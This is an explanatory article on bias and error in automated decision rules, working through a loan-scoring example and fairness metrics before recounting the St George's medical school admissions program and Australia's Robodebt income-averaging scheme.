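# Biased and flawed rules in AI systems, whether written by people or by machines

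## How rules get into computer systems and what makes them biased

An automated decision system is software that applies a rule to a person's case and returns a decision, such as whether to approve a loan, offer an interview or keep paying a benefit. The rule is biased if it systematically treats some groups of people differently from others, or produces more errors about them, in a way that its purpose does not justify. The study of this problem is usually called algorithmic fairness and draws on computer science, law and philosophy. Its main questions date from the 1970s, but the field grew quickly after 2016, when journalists examined a program that American courts used to predict reoffending.

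Rules get into computer systems in several ways. A person can write one as a points table, a formula or a line of code (a hand-written rule). A machine-learning procedure can fit one to past examples (a learned rule). Language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text of their own, have recently begun to write decision logic as code (an AI-written rule). They can also handle a case directly from a plain-language instruction, called a prompt.

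### One loan decision in four forms

In an invented example, a woman asks a bank for a loan of $8,000. She earns $2,400 a month, has held her job for two years, rents her home and missed one payment on another debt last year. The bank scores applicants using a hand-written table of points and lends to anyone who scores 60 or more.

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Income above $2,000 a month | 30 |
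| Same job for over three years / one to three years | 20 / 10 |
| Missed payments in the past year: none / one | 30 / 10 |
| Owns home / rents | 20 / 5 |

She scores 55, so the bank refuses the loan. Somebody at the bank chose the four inputs, the points and the threshold. With a threshold of 50 she would get the loan, but so would some people who would never repay it. One advantage of the table is that anyone can challenge it. She can ask why renting lowers her score by 15 points, and the bank should have an answer.

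*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, describes how even a sensible policy can go wrong when programmers turn it into software. Programmers make errors or fill the gaps in a vague policy with their own judgment, and the finished form has fields only for the facts that someone anticipated. In one system that assessed sick people for a state-provided caregiver, an assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems.

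If the bank switches to a learned rule, a machine-learning procedure uses the records of its past loans to find the weights that best predict a target, the quantity the bank wants to forecast. People no longer decide that income is worth 30 points, but they still choose the records, the inputs, the threshold and the target. The target matters most. Predicting which borrowers will miss three payments in the first year produces a different rule from predicting which will make the bank a profit, and the second rule may favor borrowers who pay late fees for years. If the target is loan officers' past approvals, the rule will reproduce the officers' habits, much as a program at St George's medical school in London copied past admissions decisions in the 1980s. The records are also incomplete, since they show repayment only for people who received a loan.

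Having to name a target for a learned rule has some advantage, according to the textbook chapter, which cites work by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on rules for allocating housing assistance. Housing authorities ranked veterans above households with especially heavy rents, although helping those households seems closer to the policy's basic goal, and the authorities rarely explained why. A learned rule would have forced them to state their goal. The drawback is that every aim then has to fit into one number, and considerations such as need are easier to include in a points table.

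In the AI-written version, a developer at the bank gives a language model the list of fields on the loan application form and asks for a function that approves or refuses applications. The code might reject anyone with a missed payment, or require an income of at least four times the monthly installment. No one at the bank set those numbers, but the developer did choose the wording of the request and the list of fields. If the list includes age or marital status, the code may use them. Researchers have run bias tests on code of this sort. The code is as easy to read as the points table, but that only helps if someone reads it before it goes live.

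A bank that uses a prompt sends the model each application with an instruction such as "approve applicants who are likely to repay," so there is no code to read. The word "likely" replaces the threshold, without a number to define it. The bank chooses the wording, the model and the details it includes, but nobody writes down how much weight income or a missed payment carries, and the same application may get different answers on different days. The computer scientist Rediet Abebe and colleagues, whom the textbook chapter quotes, saw a benefit in how computing requires "explicit choices about inputs, objectives, constraints, and assumptions." This is true of the points table and, for the most part, the learned rule, but a bank that uses a prompt can skip most of those choices.

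### Early arguments about programs and their makers

The idea that a program carries its maker's assumptions goes back at least to Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, an excerpt from his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum (1976) called the programmer a "creator of universes for which he alone is the lawgiver." When such a universe misbehaves, the cause can only be something the programmer did, which he can presumably come to understand and undo.

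*On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) describes computer systems whose rules had no identifiable author. Governments and armies relied on huge programs that teams of programmers had patched together over many years, and most of the original programmers had moved on by the time such a system came into use. The systems then made decisions by rules that nobody knew explicitly, and nobody could safely change the rules because any substantial change was likely to break the whole system. By contrast, when Weizenbaum's father used to invoke the ultimate authority with the words "it is written," Weizenbaum could read what was written, imagine its author and disagree.

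The bank's points table has a lawgiver in the 1976 sense. Its learned rule and its prompt look more like the 1972 systems, except that particular people chose the rule's target and the prompt's wording and can answer for those choices.

Weizenbaum also argued that computers should not make judicial or psychiatric decisions, because even their correct decisions would rest on grounds that no human being should accept. The philosopher James Moor disagreed. His paper *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) treated a computer's competence as a matter of evidence. A computer can be judged by its record when events clearly show whether its decisions were right, as in betting on horses, and by the reasons it gives when they don't, as in grading students. His example was MYCIN, a program that used more than 200 hand-written rules to advise doctors on treating bacterial infections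 and could explain its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

Lending falls between those two cases because there is a clear record for people who got a loan and none for people who did not. An average such as 75% can also hide a group for whom the advice is much worse. Moor did reserve the choice of basic goals and values for humans, and choosing the target of a learned rule comes close to that.

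Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave the subject much of its vocabulary in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favor of others. Both conditions must hold, so a one-off error that hurts a customer does not count, and neither does a regular error that leads to no unfair outcome. They also sorted biases by origin.

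Pre-existing bias comes from society, or from the people who build or commission the system. One example is a program that applied the British Nationality Act of 1981, including its provision that a man is the father of only his legitimate children, while a woman is the mother of all of hers. Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools. If a bank's form rejected names with letters outside the English alphabet, some applicants would wait longer for that reason alone. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the world or the users no longer match the design. A rule that gives applicants points for staying three years in one job may have been reasonable when most people did so, but it penalizes the young once employers move to short contracts. One system can have more than one kind of bias. If Parliament had changed the nationality law and nobody had updated the program, it would have kept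 applying the old provision.

### Unreliable rules and unfair rules

A rule is unreliable if it is wrong for many people, and unfair if it is wrong more often for some groups or harsher on them. Many bad rules are both, but a rule can have one fault without the other. A bank that decided loans by tossing a coin would refuse good and bad borrowers of every group at the same rate, so its rule would pass most comparisons between groups and still be worthless. A rule that is right 97% of the time can be seriously unfair if most of its mistakes affect widows.

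Arvind Narayanan suspects that many hiring tools work no better than a coin flip. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he points out that vendors advertise the bias audits their products have passed but, as far as he is aware, have never let independent auditors check whether the products predict anything useful, such as job performance. In one test, a video-analysis tool named Retorio gave the same candidate video much higher scores after the testers digitally added a bookshelf or glasses.

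Adding a bookshelf and comparing the scores resembles the paired test, the simplest check for bias. A tester runs the rule on two cases that differ only in a sensitive attribute, meaning a characteristic such as race, sex or age that law or morality restricts as a basis for decisions. The bank's tester would submit one application twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's. If the answers keep differing over enough repetitions to rule out chance, the tester has found direct discrimination, which means the rule treats someone worse because of the attribute itself.

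Indirect discrimination is harder to catch. It occurs when a requirement that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. (American law makes a similar distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact.) The rule that took 15 points from the applicant for renting doesn't mention ethnicity. But if one ethnic group rents far more than another, the loss falls mainly on that group, and whether the rule is justified depends on whether renting predicts repayment well enough.

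Renting might then act as a proxy, a measure that stands in for something else. Designers choose some proxies on purpose. Police forces, for example, use arrests to stand for crimes, although many crimes never lead to an arrest. Other proxies come in unnoticed, as inputs that correlate with a sensitive attribute. Scholars still disagree about when a correlated trait should count as a proxy for race or sex, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*.

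Proxies undermine a popular principle called fairness through unawareness, which holds that a rule is fair if it does not use sensitive attributes as inputs. Amazon tried this in 2015 with a model for screening résumés. A chapter also titled *Algorithmic Fairness*, on the researcher Hilde Weerts's website, recounts that the model marked down résumés containing the word "women's," as in "women's chess club captain," even though it did not explicitly use the applicant's gender. Amazon stressed that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. According to the chapter, when past decisions favored one group, a sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the pattern with or without the sensitive attribute.

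A paired test that changed only a box marked "sex" would have missed the fault in that model, because any rule that ignores the box passes such a test. The tester would also have to change the chess club, and judge how much else should change with it. Unawareness also has a practical drawback, because a bank that keeps no record of ethnicity cannot count its mistakes by ethnic group.

### Three ways to compare groups

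Counting mistakes by group can reveal what a paired test misses. Suppose the bank's rule flags applicants it predicts will default, and the bank later learns, unrealistically, whether each applicant would have defaulted. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 in A and 200 in B would default. In both groups, the rule flags 80% of those who would default and wrongly flags 10% of those who would not.

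| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 100 | 200 |
| – caught | 80 | 160 |
| – missed | 20 | 40 |
| Would repay | 900 | 800 |
| – wrongly flagged | 90 | 80 |
| All flags | 170 | 240 |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 80/170 = 47% | 160/240 = 67% |

Equal selection rates would require the rule to flag the same share of each group. It flags 17% of A and 24% of B, so it doesn't meet this requirement. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this measure statistical parity. She considers it well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but hard to justify for predictions of crime.

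Equal error rates require the rule to make each kind of mistake equally often in both groups, and it does. In each group, it flags 10% of the people it should leave alone (the false positive rate) and misses 20% of the true cases (the false negative rate).

Equal precision requires a flag to be right equally often in both groups. The rule fails this test badly, because more than half of its flags in group A are wrong, compared with a third in group B. A loan officer therefore has much better reason to believe a flag about a member of group B.

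### Why no rule can satisfy them all

The bank could try to raise its precision in group A to 67%. To do that while still catching 80 defaulters, it can flag only 120 people there, 40 of them wrongly. Those 40 are among 900 reliable borrowers, so the false positive rate in group A is 4.4%, while in group B it is still 10%. Reliable borrowers in B are then more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged.

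No cleverer rule would get the bank out of this, and a little arithmetic shows why. Write p for the share of true cases in a group, its base rate. The number of correct flags depends on p and on the share of true cases the rule catches. Precision then fixes how many wrong flags come with them, and dividing those by the number of people who are not true cases gives the false positive rate. Chouldechova puts the steps together in one equation:

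false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × share of true cases caught

If a rule has the same precision for both groups and catches the same share of true cases in each, the last two factors are equal. The first factor is 1/9 for group A and 1/4 for group B, so the false positive rates must differ. In general, the rates can be equal only if the groups have equal base rates, the rule never raises a wrong flag, or the rule never catches a true case.

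The result came out of the dispute over COMPAS, the score for predicting reoffending. The journalists' outlet, ProPublica, reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk rating was equally predictive for both groups. Chouldechova showed that when a rating is equally predictive for two groups that reoffend at different rates, some gap in error rates is unavoidable. In the data, which covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended.

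How much the gap matters depends on what happens to people who are flagged. Chouldechova finds that under a simple policy with one lenient and one harsh penalty, the difference between two groups' average penalties equals the difference in their flagging rates times the difference between the penalties. Suppose the bank lends to people it has flagged but charges them five percentage points more interest. After the repair, reliable borrowers in B pay on average about 0.28 percentage points more than reliable borrowers in A. When flagged people get extra help, as in some probation programs, the same gap benefits the group with more wrong flags.

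Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores between 0 and 1 rather than yes-or-no flags. They showed that three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The first is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people in a group with a score of 0.3 turn out to be true cases. The second is that true cases have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that everyone else does too.

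The bank's two groups illustrate this. Let x be the average score of people who would repay and y the average score of people who would default. The conditions require each average to be the same in A and B. Under calibration, a group's average score must equal its base rate, so 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.1 for A and 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2 for B. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means the bank knows for certain who will default. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical, and the bank could meet all three conditions by giving everybody the average score, but this would not help it choose borrowers.

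Kleinberg and colleagues also show that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only in cases close to one of the two exceptions. The theorem applies whether the scores come from a points table, a learned rule, a language model or a loan officer.

Philosophers disagree about the moral question of what a bank or a court should do about this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Hedden argues that calibration within groups is the only one of the statistical measures that fairness requires, because without it the same score would be different evidence about different people. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King use the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a sign of whether the decision maker cares equally about each group. In the bank's original rule, that ratio is 90 to 20 in group A and 80 to 40 in group B, or 4.5 against 2, which is a warning sign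 even though the error rates are equal. The repaired rule has a ratio of 2 in both groups, so it is fairer by this measure but less fair by error rates.

Ben Green and Lily Hu object that treating a conflict between statistics as proof that fairness is impossible is "mistaking the map for the territory." They have a point, because the theorems are arithmetic about two groups and a set of outcomes and don't settle whether the bank should be making the decision this way at all. Narayanan treats the measures as diagnostics that can alert people to discrimination in the wider system, and thinks nobody should impose them as constraints. On that view, the difference in base rates needs as much scrutiny as the rule. If the bank has charged group B higher interest for years, it has caused some of B's extra defaults. The chapter on Weerts's site distinguishes records that distort reality from records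 that accurately describe an unjust one, and *Algorithmic Fairness* warns that nobody can tell from the data alone which kind they have.

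## St George's medical school: a program that copied past admissions decisions

In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London had about 2,000 applicants a year for 150 places. Staff used to reject three-quarters of the applicants based on their forms alone. About 70% of those interviewed received an offer, so this first screening decided most cases. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, was one of the people who read the forms, and in the 1970s he began writing a program to do the job instead. He wanted to save time and hoped to remove inconsistencies between readers, since the program would apply the same calculation to every applicant.

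According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Franglen studied how the readers sorted the forms and then built a program to imitate them. He kept adjusting it, and in 1979 the school had both the program and the readers assess that year's applications. They agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all of the first-round selection.

The program falls somewhere between a hand-written rule and a learned one. Franglen fitted the weights to past decisions himself, without a machine-learning procedure, although a review on the law site Jotwell describes the school as having "trained" an algorithm.

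### How the program scored an applicant

The program used the form that applicants submitted through the Universities Central Council on Admissions (UCCA), the national clearing house. The form had no question about race. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reported that the school deduced race from the applicant's surname and place of birth, and labelled each applicant "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian." The program combined this label with the applicant's sex and other details from the form into a single score, which the school used to decide who got an interview. A non-European name took 15 points off an applicant's score, and being a woman took off three points on average.

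In November 1986, Joe Collier, a clinical pharmacologist and senior lecturer at the school, saw how the weights affected an applicant's score. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls watching a junior administrator, William Evans, enter an application. Collier asked him to make the applicant male and Caucasian, and the score was 19. The score for the same applicant as a non-Caucasian woman was 37. Evans explained that the school would interview the first candidate and reject the second.

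A high score therefore hurt an applicant's chances. IEEE Spectrum describes the points as deducted from an applicant's score, but on Collier's account the program added them. Both accounts agree on the amounts, since 15 points for ethnicity and three for sex make up the whole gap of 18. By the same weights, the candidate would have scored about 22 as a white woman and 34 as a non-white man, so ethnicity accounted for most of the gap, as Evans told Collier.

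Collier also remembers seeing questions about gender and ethnicity on the screen, which Evans could answer either way. If that is right, the program probably only applied the penalty, and the only judgment left to the person at the keyboard was guessing the applicant's race by deciding whether the surname sounded foreign.

### What the agreement figure measured

The school's administrators took the 90 to 95% figure as proof that the program could replace the selectors. This was reasonable given their aim, since they had no complaint about the selectors' decisions and wanted to get the same ones with less work. But the figure showed only that the program copied the selectors well, not whether the selectors had been choosing the right people. Because their decisions were the standard, any prejudice in them counted as correct. Lowry and Macpherson concluded that the program had added no prejudice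 of its own and was "merely reflecting that already in the system."

The figure is also less impressive than it looks. The selectors rejected three-quarters of applicants, so a program that rejected everyone would have agreed with them 75% of the time.

The rate of agreement with the selectors also could not have distinguished a biased program from a fair one. The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the law on race discrimination, later estimated that as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year might have missed an interview purely because of their race or sex. A second program that copied the selectors perfectly, except that it ignored race and sex, would have invited those 60 people and, if the number of interviews stayed the same, turned away 60 others. With 120 different decisions out of 2,000, it would have agreed with the selectors 94% of the time, about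 as often as Franglen's program did. Anyone trying to raise its agreement above 94% would have had a reason to put the penalties for race and sex back in.

The 60 is a rough number. Lowry and Macpherson give it as a yearly figure for race and sex together. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, an article in Times Higher Education, gives it as the number of non-Caucasian candidates who could have lost an interview in one year. Neither explains the calculation. The natural method would be to take a year's applicants, remove the penalty points and count how many more would have qualified for an interview. That count would be an upper limit, because the school could not have interviewed all of them without holding more interviews or dropping other applicants.

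A better test would have been whether the people the program picked went on to do well as students and doctors. That is harder to run, because the school had no results for the people it rejected. The school could at least have asked why a surname should count. One possible reason was that some overseas doctors struggled with English. Lowry and Macpherson thought this concern valid in general but dismissed it here, since anyone applying through UCCA would have had a good command of English. They were more indulgent toward discrimination against women, writing that it was "easy to see" why employers might discriminate, given the risk of time off for family commitments, although they wanted hospitals to respond by providing childcare.

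Removing ethnicity and sex from the program might not have removed its bias. Barocas and Selbst (2014), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, doubt that designers can always separate legitimate criteria from forbidden ones. If Franglen had refitted the remaining factors to the selectors' choices, some of the bias could have returned through other details on the form, where it would have been harder to find, much as bias got into Amazon's résumé model.

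### How two lecturers exposed it

Several people had already looked at the program and let it pass. A senior committee reviewed it before the school adopted it and, according to Collier, saw nothing wrong. In 1984 Evans told his manager that it discriminated. According to an internal memo, the reply was that such matters "should be kept confidential," in case Collier, who was known for his interest in racial questions, heard of them. IEEE Spectrum also describes an internal review in which staff noticed that name and place of birth affected the score. Franglen assured them that the rules came from previous admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. He was right about where the rules came from, and the program discriminated because it copied those past decisions.

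The school later said it had no idea that the program contained a racial element, and that nobody had raised the point when the program came up for review. This may have been true of most of the staff, but it is hard to believe of the whole institution, given Evans's warning and the internal review.

Collier had been suspicious for some time. Interviewers could see a handwritten number on each application form, and he wrote four letters to the dean, Richard West, asking about selection. He received one reply, which did not address his concerns. In a corridor, West told Collier that he would not understand the computer program. In 1986, Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist, had published a paper on the surnames and sex of final-year students at London's medical schools. The paper showed that some schools had far fewer students with non-European names than others, but it could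 not show that any school had turned down a better-qualified applicant because of a name. *Remembering Dr Aggrey Burke FRCPsych (1943-2025)*, a tribute from the university, City St George's, is therefore a little generous in crediting the paper with clear evidence of racial and sexual discrimination.

In a minute at Evans's screen, Collier ran the paired test that the paper lacked. One trial was enough because the program would give the same answer every time. He had changed sex and ethnicity together, so the effect of each had to be read from the program's weights rather than from the two scores. Franglen happened to walk in while Collier was still in the room. Collier told him the program was illegal and had to stop, and Franglen replied, "It used to be worse." He may have meant an earlier version of the program or the selectors before it. The next day Collier and Burke wrote to the Commission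 for Racial Equality, with copies to the Equal Opportunities Commission and the dean.

Nobody could have tested the old selectors this way. If one of them had rejected a well-qualified applicant named Patel, he could have pointed to a lukewarm reference, and might have believed that was the reason. An investigator could not have made him forget the form and judge it again with the name changed to Palmer. To prove discrimination, the investigator would have needed statistics on many applicants with similar qualifications, and since the form did not record race, those statistics would have had to rely on surnames. Franglen's program turned the selectors' habit into a number, 15, that anyone could look up. IEEE Spectrum argues that discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time and that St George's was caught only because it had put its discrimination into a program.

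Still, the program had been in use for years before anyone outside the school heard about the number. The explicit weights made proof easy to get, but they gave the committee, the dean and Evans's manager no incentive to look for it.

### A school with more minority students than most

St George's penalized minority applicants, yet it looked better than most of its rivals on the usual measure, the share of minority students. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, although Burke and Collier's survey found 16% at the Royal Free.

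Part of the explanation is that many of them were admitted without the program. British universities fill their remaining places each summer, after exam results come out, in a round called clearing. Younge reports that 37% of the non-Caucasian students at St George's had entered through clearing, compared with 11% of the Caucasian students. The non-Caucasian students had the grades, so the school saw a diverse student body and no sign of a problem. If 18 of 150 entrants belonged to minorities, about seven of the 18 would have come through clearing, and the minority share among students who entered by the ordinary route would have been about 9%. This estimate is rough because it mixes figures from different counts, but it suggests that clearing hid part of the program's effect and does not explain the whole gap with Westminster.

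The other part may be who applied. As Lowry and Macpherson pointed out, the percentage of minority students means little without the percentage among applicants, which nobody knew. A student body that is 12% minority is a poor result for a school where 30% of applicants belong to minorities, but a remarkable one for a school where only 5% do.

The school's record is evidence against St George's being unusually prejudiced. Lowry and Macpherson found the comparison "more worrying than reassuring" because of what it implied about the other schools, which had no program to inspect. But the record doesn't justify the 15 points, because an applicant who lost an interview over her surname gained nothing when someone else with a foreign name got a place in August.

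### The finding and what followed

The Commission's report, published in February 1988, concluded that the school had directly discriminated on racial grounds, contrary to the Race Relations Act 1976. The discrimination was direct rather than indirect, even though surname and birthplace were proxies, because the school used them to work out an applicant's race and then marked the applicant down for it. Lowry and Macpherson also report a finding of sexual discrimination.

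The Commission decided not to serve the school with a formal non-discrimination notice. The school had cooperated fully, accepted the findings, scrapped the program and revised its admissions procedures. It also tried to contact people who might have suffered, and it offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected. Collier says the program ran for four years. At up to 60 lost interviews a year, as many as 240 people missed out on one. If 70% of them would have received offers, the same rate as for other interviewees, about 170 offers were lost. Three places are few by comparison, even though the old selectors would presumably have rejected many of the same people.

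Collier's colleagues ostracized him. They told him he had brought the school into disrepute and had lost any chance of becoming a professor. Years later, he did become one and received a public apology. Burke had predicted that the school would treat Collier, who is white, as a traitor and be easier on Burke himself.

The Commission criticized the many selection staff who did not know what the program contained. It recommended that everyone who uses a program to select applicants find out what is in it, and that no one person have sole charge of any stage. It also wanted UCCA to ask applicants about their ethnic origin. The form had not asked about race, but St George's had used race in selection anyway, and no one else had been able to measure the result.

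The government was slower to apply that lesson to women. Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988) records a written answer in which the education minister Robert Jackson urged universities to monitor their admissions for discrimination. He added that there was no general evidence of discrimination against women, who made up almost 50% of enrolments. St George's had taken similar reassurance from the makeup of its student body.

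St George's had scrapped its program by 1990, when ethnic monitoring of university applicants began. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* used that year's applications to examine all 28 British medical schools, covering 6,901 people. Minority applicants were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.74), even after the researchers allowed for educational and some other differences. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, so selectors across the country were apparently still influenced by applicants' names. The researchers took this finding as a sign of direct discrimination.

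## Robodebt: a false assumption about income applied automatically

Robodebt was the popular name for an automated system that the Australian government used from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. People wrote its central rule by hand, and it was much simpler than the program at St George's. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights (two-week periods) and treated the result as the person's income in each one. Benefits depended on what the person had actually earned each fortnight, so this method, called income averaging, could produce a debt for someone who had reported every dollar correctly.

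The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia's ruling in a class action over the scheme. The average claim was about A$4,070, and the government recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of those people. Robodebt was supposed to calculate what people already owed, unlike a model that predicts who might commit welfare fraud, such as the one Amsterdam later tried to build.

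### How averaging produced a debt

As an illustration, suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight at a fruit-packing plant for 13 fortnights. The job ends, and for the next 13 fortnights she earns nothing and receives a benefit of $600. Her income for the year is $26,000, so averaging assigns $1,000 to every fortnight, including those in which she truthfully reported zero. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100, the rule finds that she received too much:

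($1,000 − $100) × 0.50 = $450 a fortnight

$450 × 13 fortnights = $5,850

She owes none of this. The tax office had her annual income right, and the whole error came from averaging it across fortnights.

The same invented income test gives different results for other workers who report honestly.

| Worker | Earnings | Averaged income | False debt for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, on a part benefit all year | $1,000 every fortnight | $1,000 | $0 |
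| Seasonal, on benefits for half the year | $2,000 for 13 fortnights, then nothing | $1,000 | $5,850 |
| Casual, on benefits all year | $800 and nothing in alternate fortnights | $400 | $1,950 |

The rule works for the steady worker. If she cheated by reporting only $600 a fortnight, averaging would correctly show that she had received $200 too much each time. The rule fails for the other two because any income that varies must fall below its average in some fortnights. If the worker is on benefits in one of those fortnights, an honest report looks too low.

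In the fortnights when the casual worker earned $800, averaging makes her look poorer than she was, so by the same logic she should have received $200 more each time. If the department had counted both kinds of fortnight, it would have owed her $650 for the year instead of claiming a debt from her. But the steps set out in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of a federal investigation into officials involved in the scheme, cover only fortnights in which the averaged income was higher than the reported one.

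That report describes the system as averaging over the whole year, but the court's 2021 ruling refers at one point to "the relevant period of employment." The difference matters for the seasonal worker because, with the exact dates of her packing job, the system could have assigned $2,000 to each of the right fortnights and found no debt. Exact dates would not have helped the casual worker, whose income varied within a single job.

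### Silence as proof of a debt

Robodebt differed from earlier matching of tax records and reported income because it lacked human oversight, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. A mismatch between the records is a fair reason to ask someone a question, but the system turned the difference into a debt without requiring an official to establish why the figures differed.

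According to the Federal Court of Australia, the system automatically sent the person a letter about the mismatch, with a deadline for confirming or updating the income details. If she sent nothing, or too little to explain the difference, the system treated her earlier reports as wrong and the income as earned evenly over the period. It then sent a second letter stating the debt. The government collected the debts by cutting later benefits, seizing tax refunds, taking money from bank accounts and hiring private debt collectors.

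A recipient who had moved and never saw the first letter was therefore treated the same as one who had hidden income. Those who did reply had to find payslips and bank statements, sometimes for work as far back as the 2010–11 tax year. The department could have demanded these records itself. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* argues that the scheme effectively moved the burden of proof from a powerful agency to individual recipients. In 2016 Parliament also repealed a six-year limit on recovering such debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, later recommended restoring it.

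Some recipients had been overpaid. When the department recalculated certain debts from payslips, the new figure was at least as high as the amount it had collected. Irregular work also makes honest mistakes more likely. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2022) quotes a Senate committee's account of a youth-care worker on day, afternoon and night shifts who found it impossible to report income accurately. The $1.763 billion is the total of debts that had no legal basis, but an unknown part of it matched real overpayments. The government could have established these overpayments properly by checking what people earned in each fortnight.

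An official who phoned the packing plant would have cleared the seasonal worker in a few minutes. Human checks also take time, which limits how many people a bad rule can affect before someone notices. But they help only if the person checking is free to question the rule.

Michigan's experience supports both points. From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) looked for fraud in unemployment claims and decided many cases without any staff involvement. The Associated Press (2017) reported that a state review of 22,427 of these automatic decisions found an error rate of 93%. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that, in the full review, the state reversed 85% of 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of 22,589 that had also gone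 to an investigator. The investigators probably prevented some errors, although they may have received different kinds of cases. Even in a batch of cases with some staff involvement, 72% of the reversals concerned people whose wages the agency had averaged over a whole quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In most cases in the full review, the state still found an overpayment but no intent to commit fraud, so a reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money.

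### The legal warnings

Australian officials knew about the problem with averaging before the system existed. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had proposed the scheme. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required the department to consider what a person actually earned or received in a fortnight. Separate policy advice warned that the resulting debts might be wrong.

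In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, approved further work on the proposal in a document stating that legislation would have to change. By early March, the version for Cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the Royal Commission's explanation of how officials avoided the problem. They left averaging out of the proposal and wrote, falsely, that the new approach would not change how the department assessed income. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on March 25. Ministers expected the package containing it to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure.

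One sentence would have been enough for anyone to understand the rule, so omitting it did a great deal of damage. The committee at St George's at least had a program to review, but the Australian Cabinet received no description of the rule.

By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, had rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in about 29 cases brought by recipients. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. The government neither changed the system nor took the question to a court that could have settled it for everyone, so other recipients kept getting the same letters. The Royal Commission later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance decisions of this kind and that both departments tell senior officials about them.

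The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also missed a chance to stop the scheme. Amid public criticism, the department paused the scheme in January 2017, then resumed it after the Ombudsman concluded in April that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. According to the Royal Commission, the Ombudsman received the 2014 legal advice but was falsely told that it concerned a different version of the proposal.

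In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. Two months later, in a test case brought by a recipient named Amato, the government agreed to court declarations that her averaged debt was invalid. It stopped using averaged income alone to raise debts, withdrew the debts it had already raised that way and promised to refund what it had collected on them. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary on the site of Australia's financial regulator, records that Morrison, by then prime minister, apologized in June 2020.

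### Compensation and accountability up to 2026

The first class-action settlement, in 2021, added $112 million to the refunds. Justice Murphy, who approved it, called the scheme a massive failure of public administration but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. Murphy wrote that a blunder is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

That judgment now looks too generous. The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, made public thousands of documents, many of which the recipients' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action used these documents to challenge the settlement. They alleged misfeasance in public office, which requires an official to know, or recklessly ignore the risk, that an act is unlawful and likely to cause harm. The parties reached a new settlement before the appeal was heard, so no court has ruled on whether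 the officials committed misfeasance.

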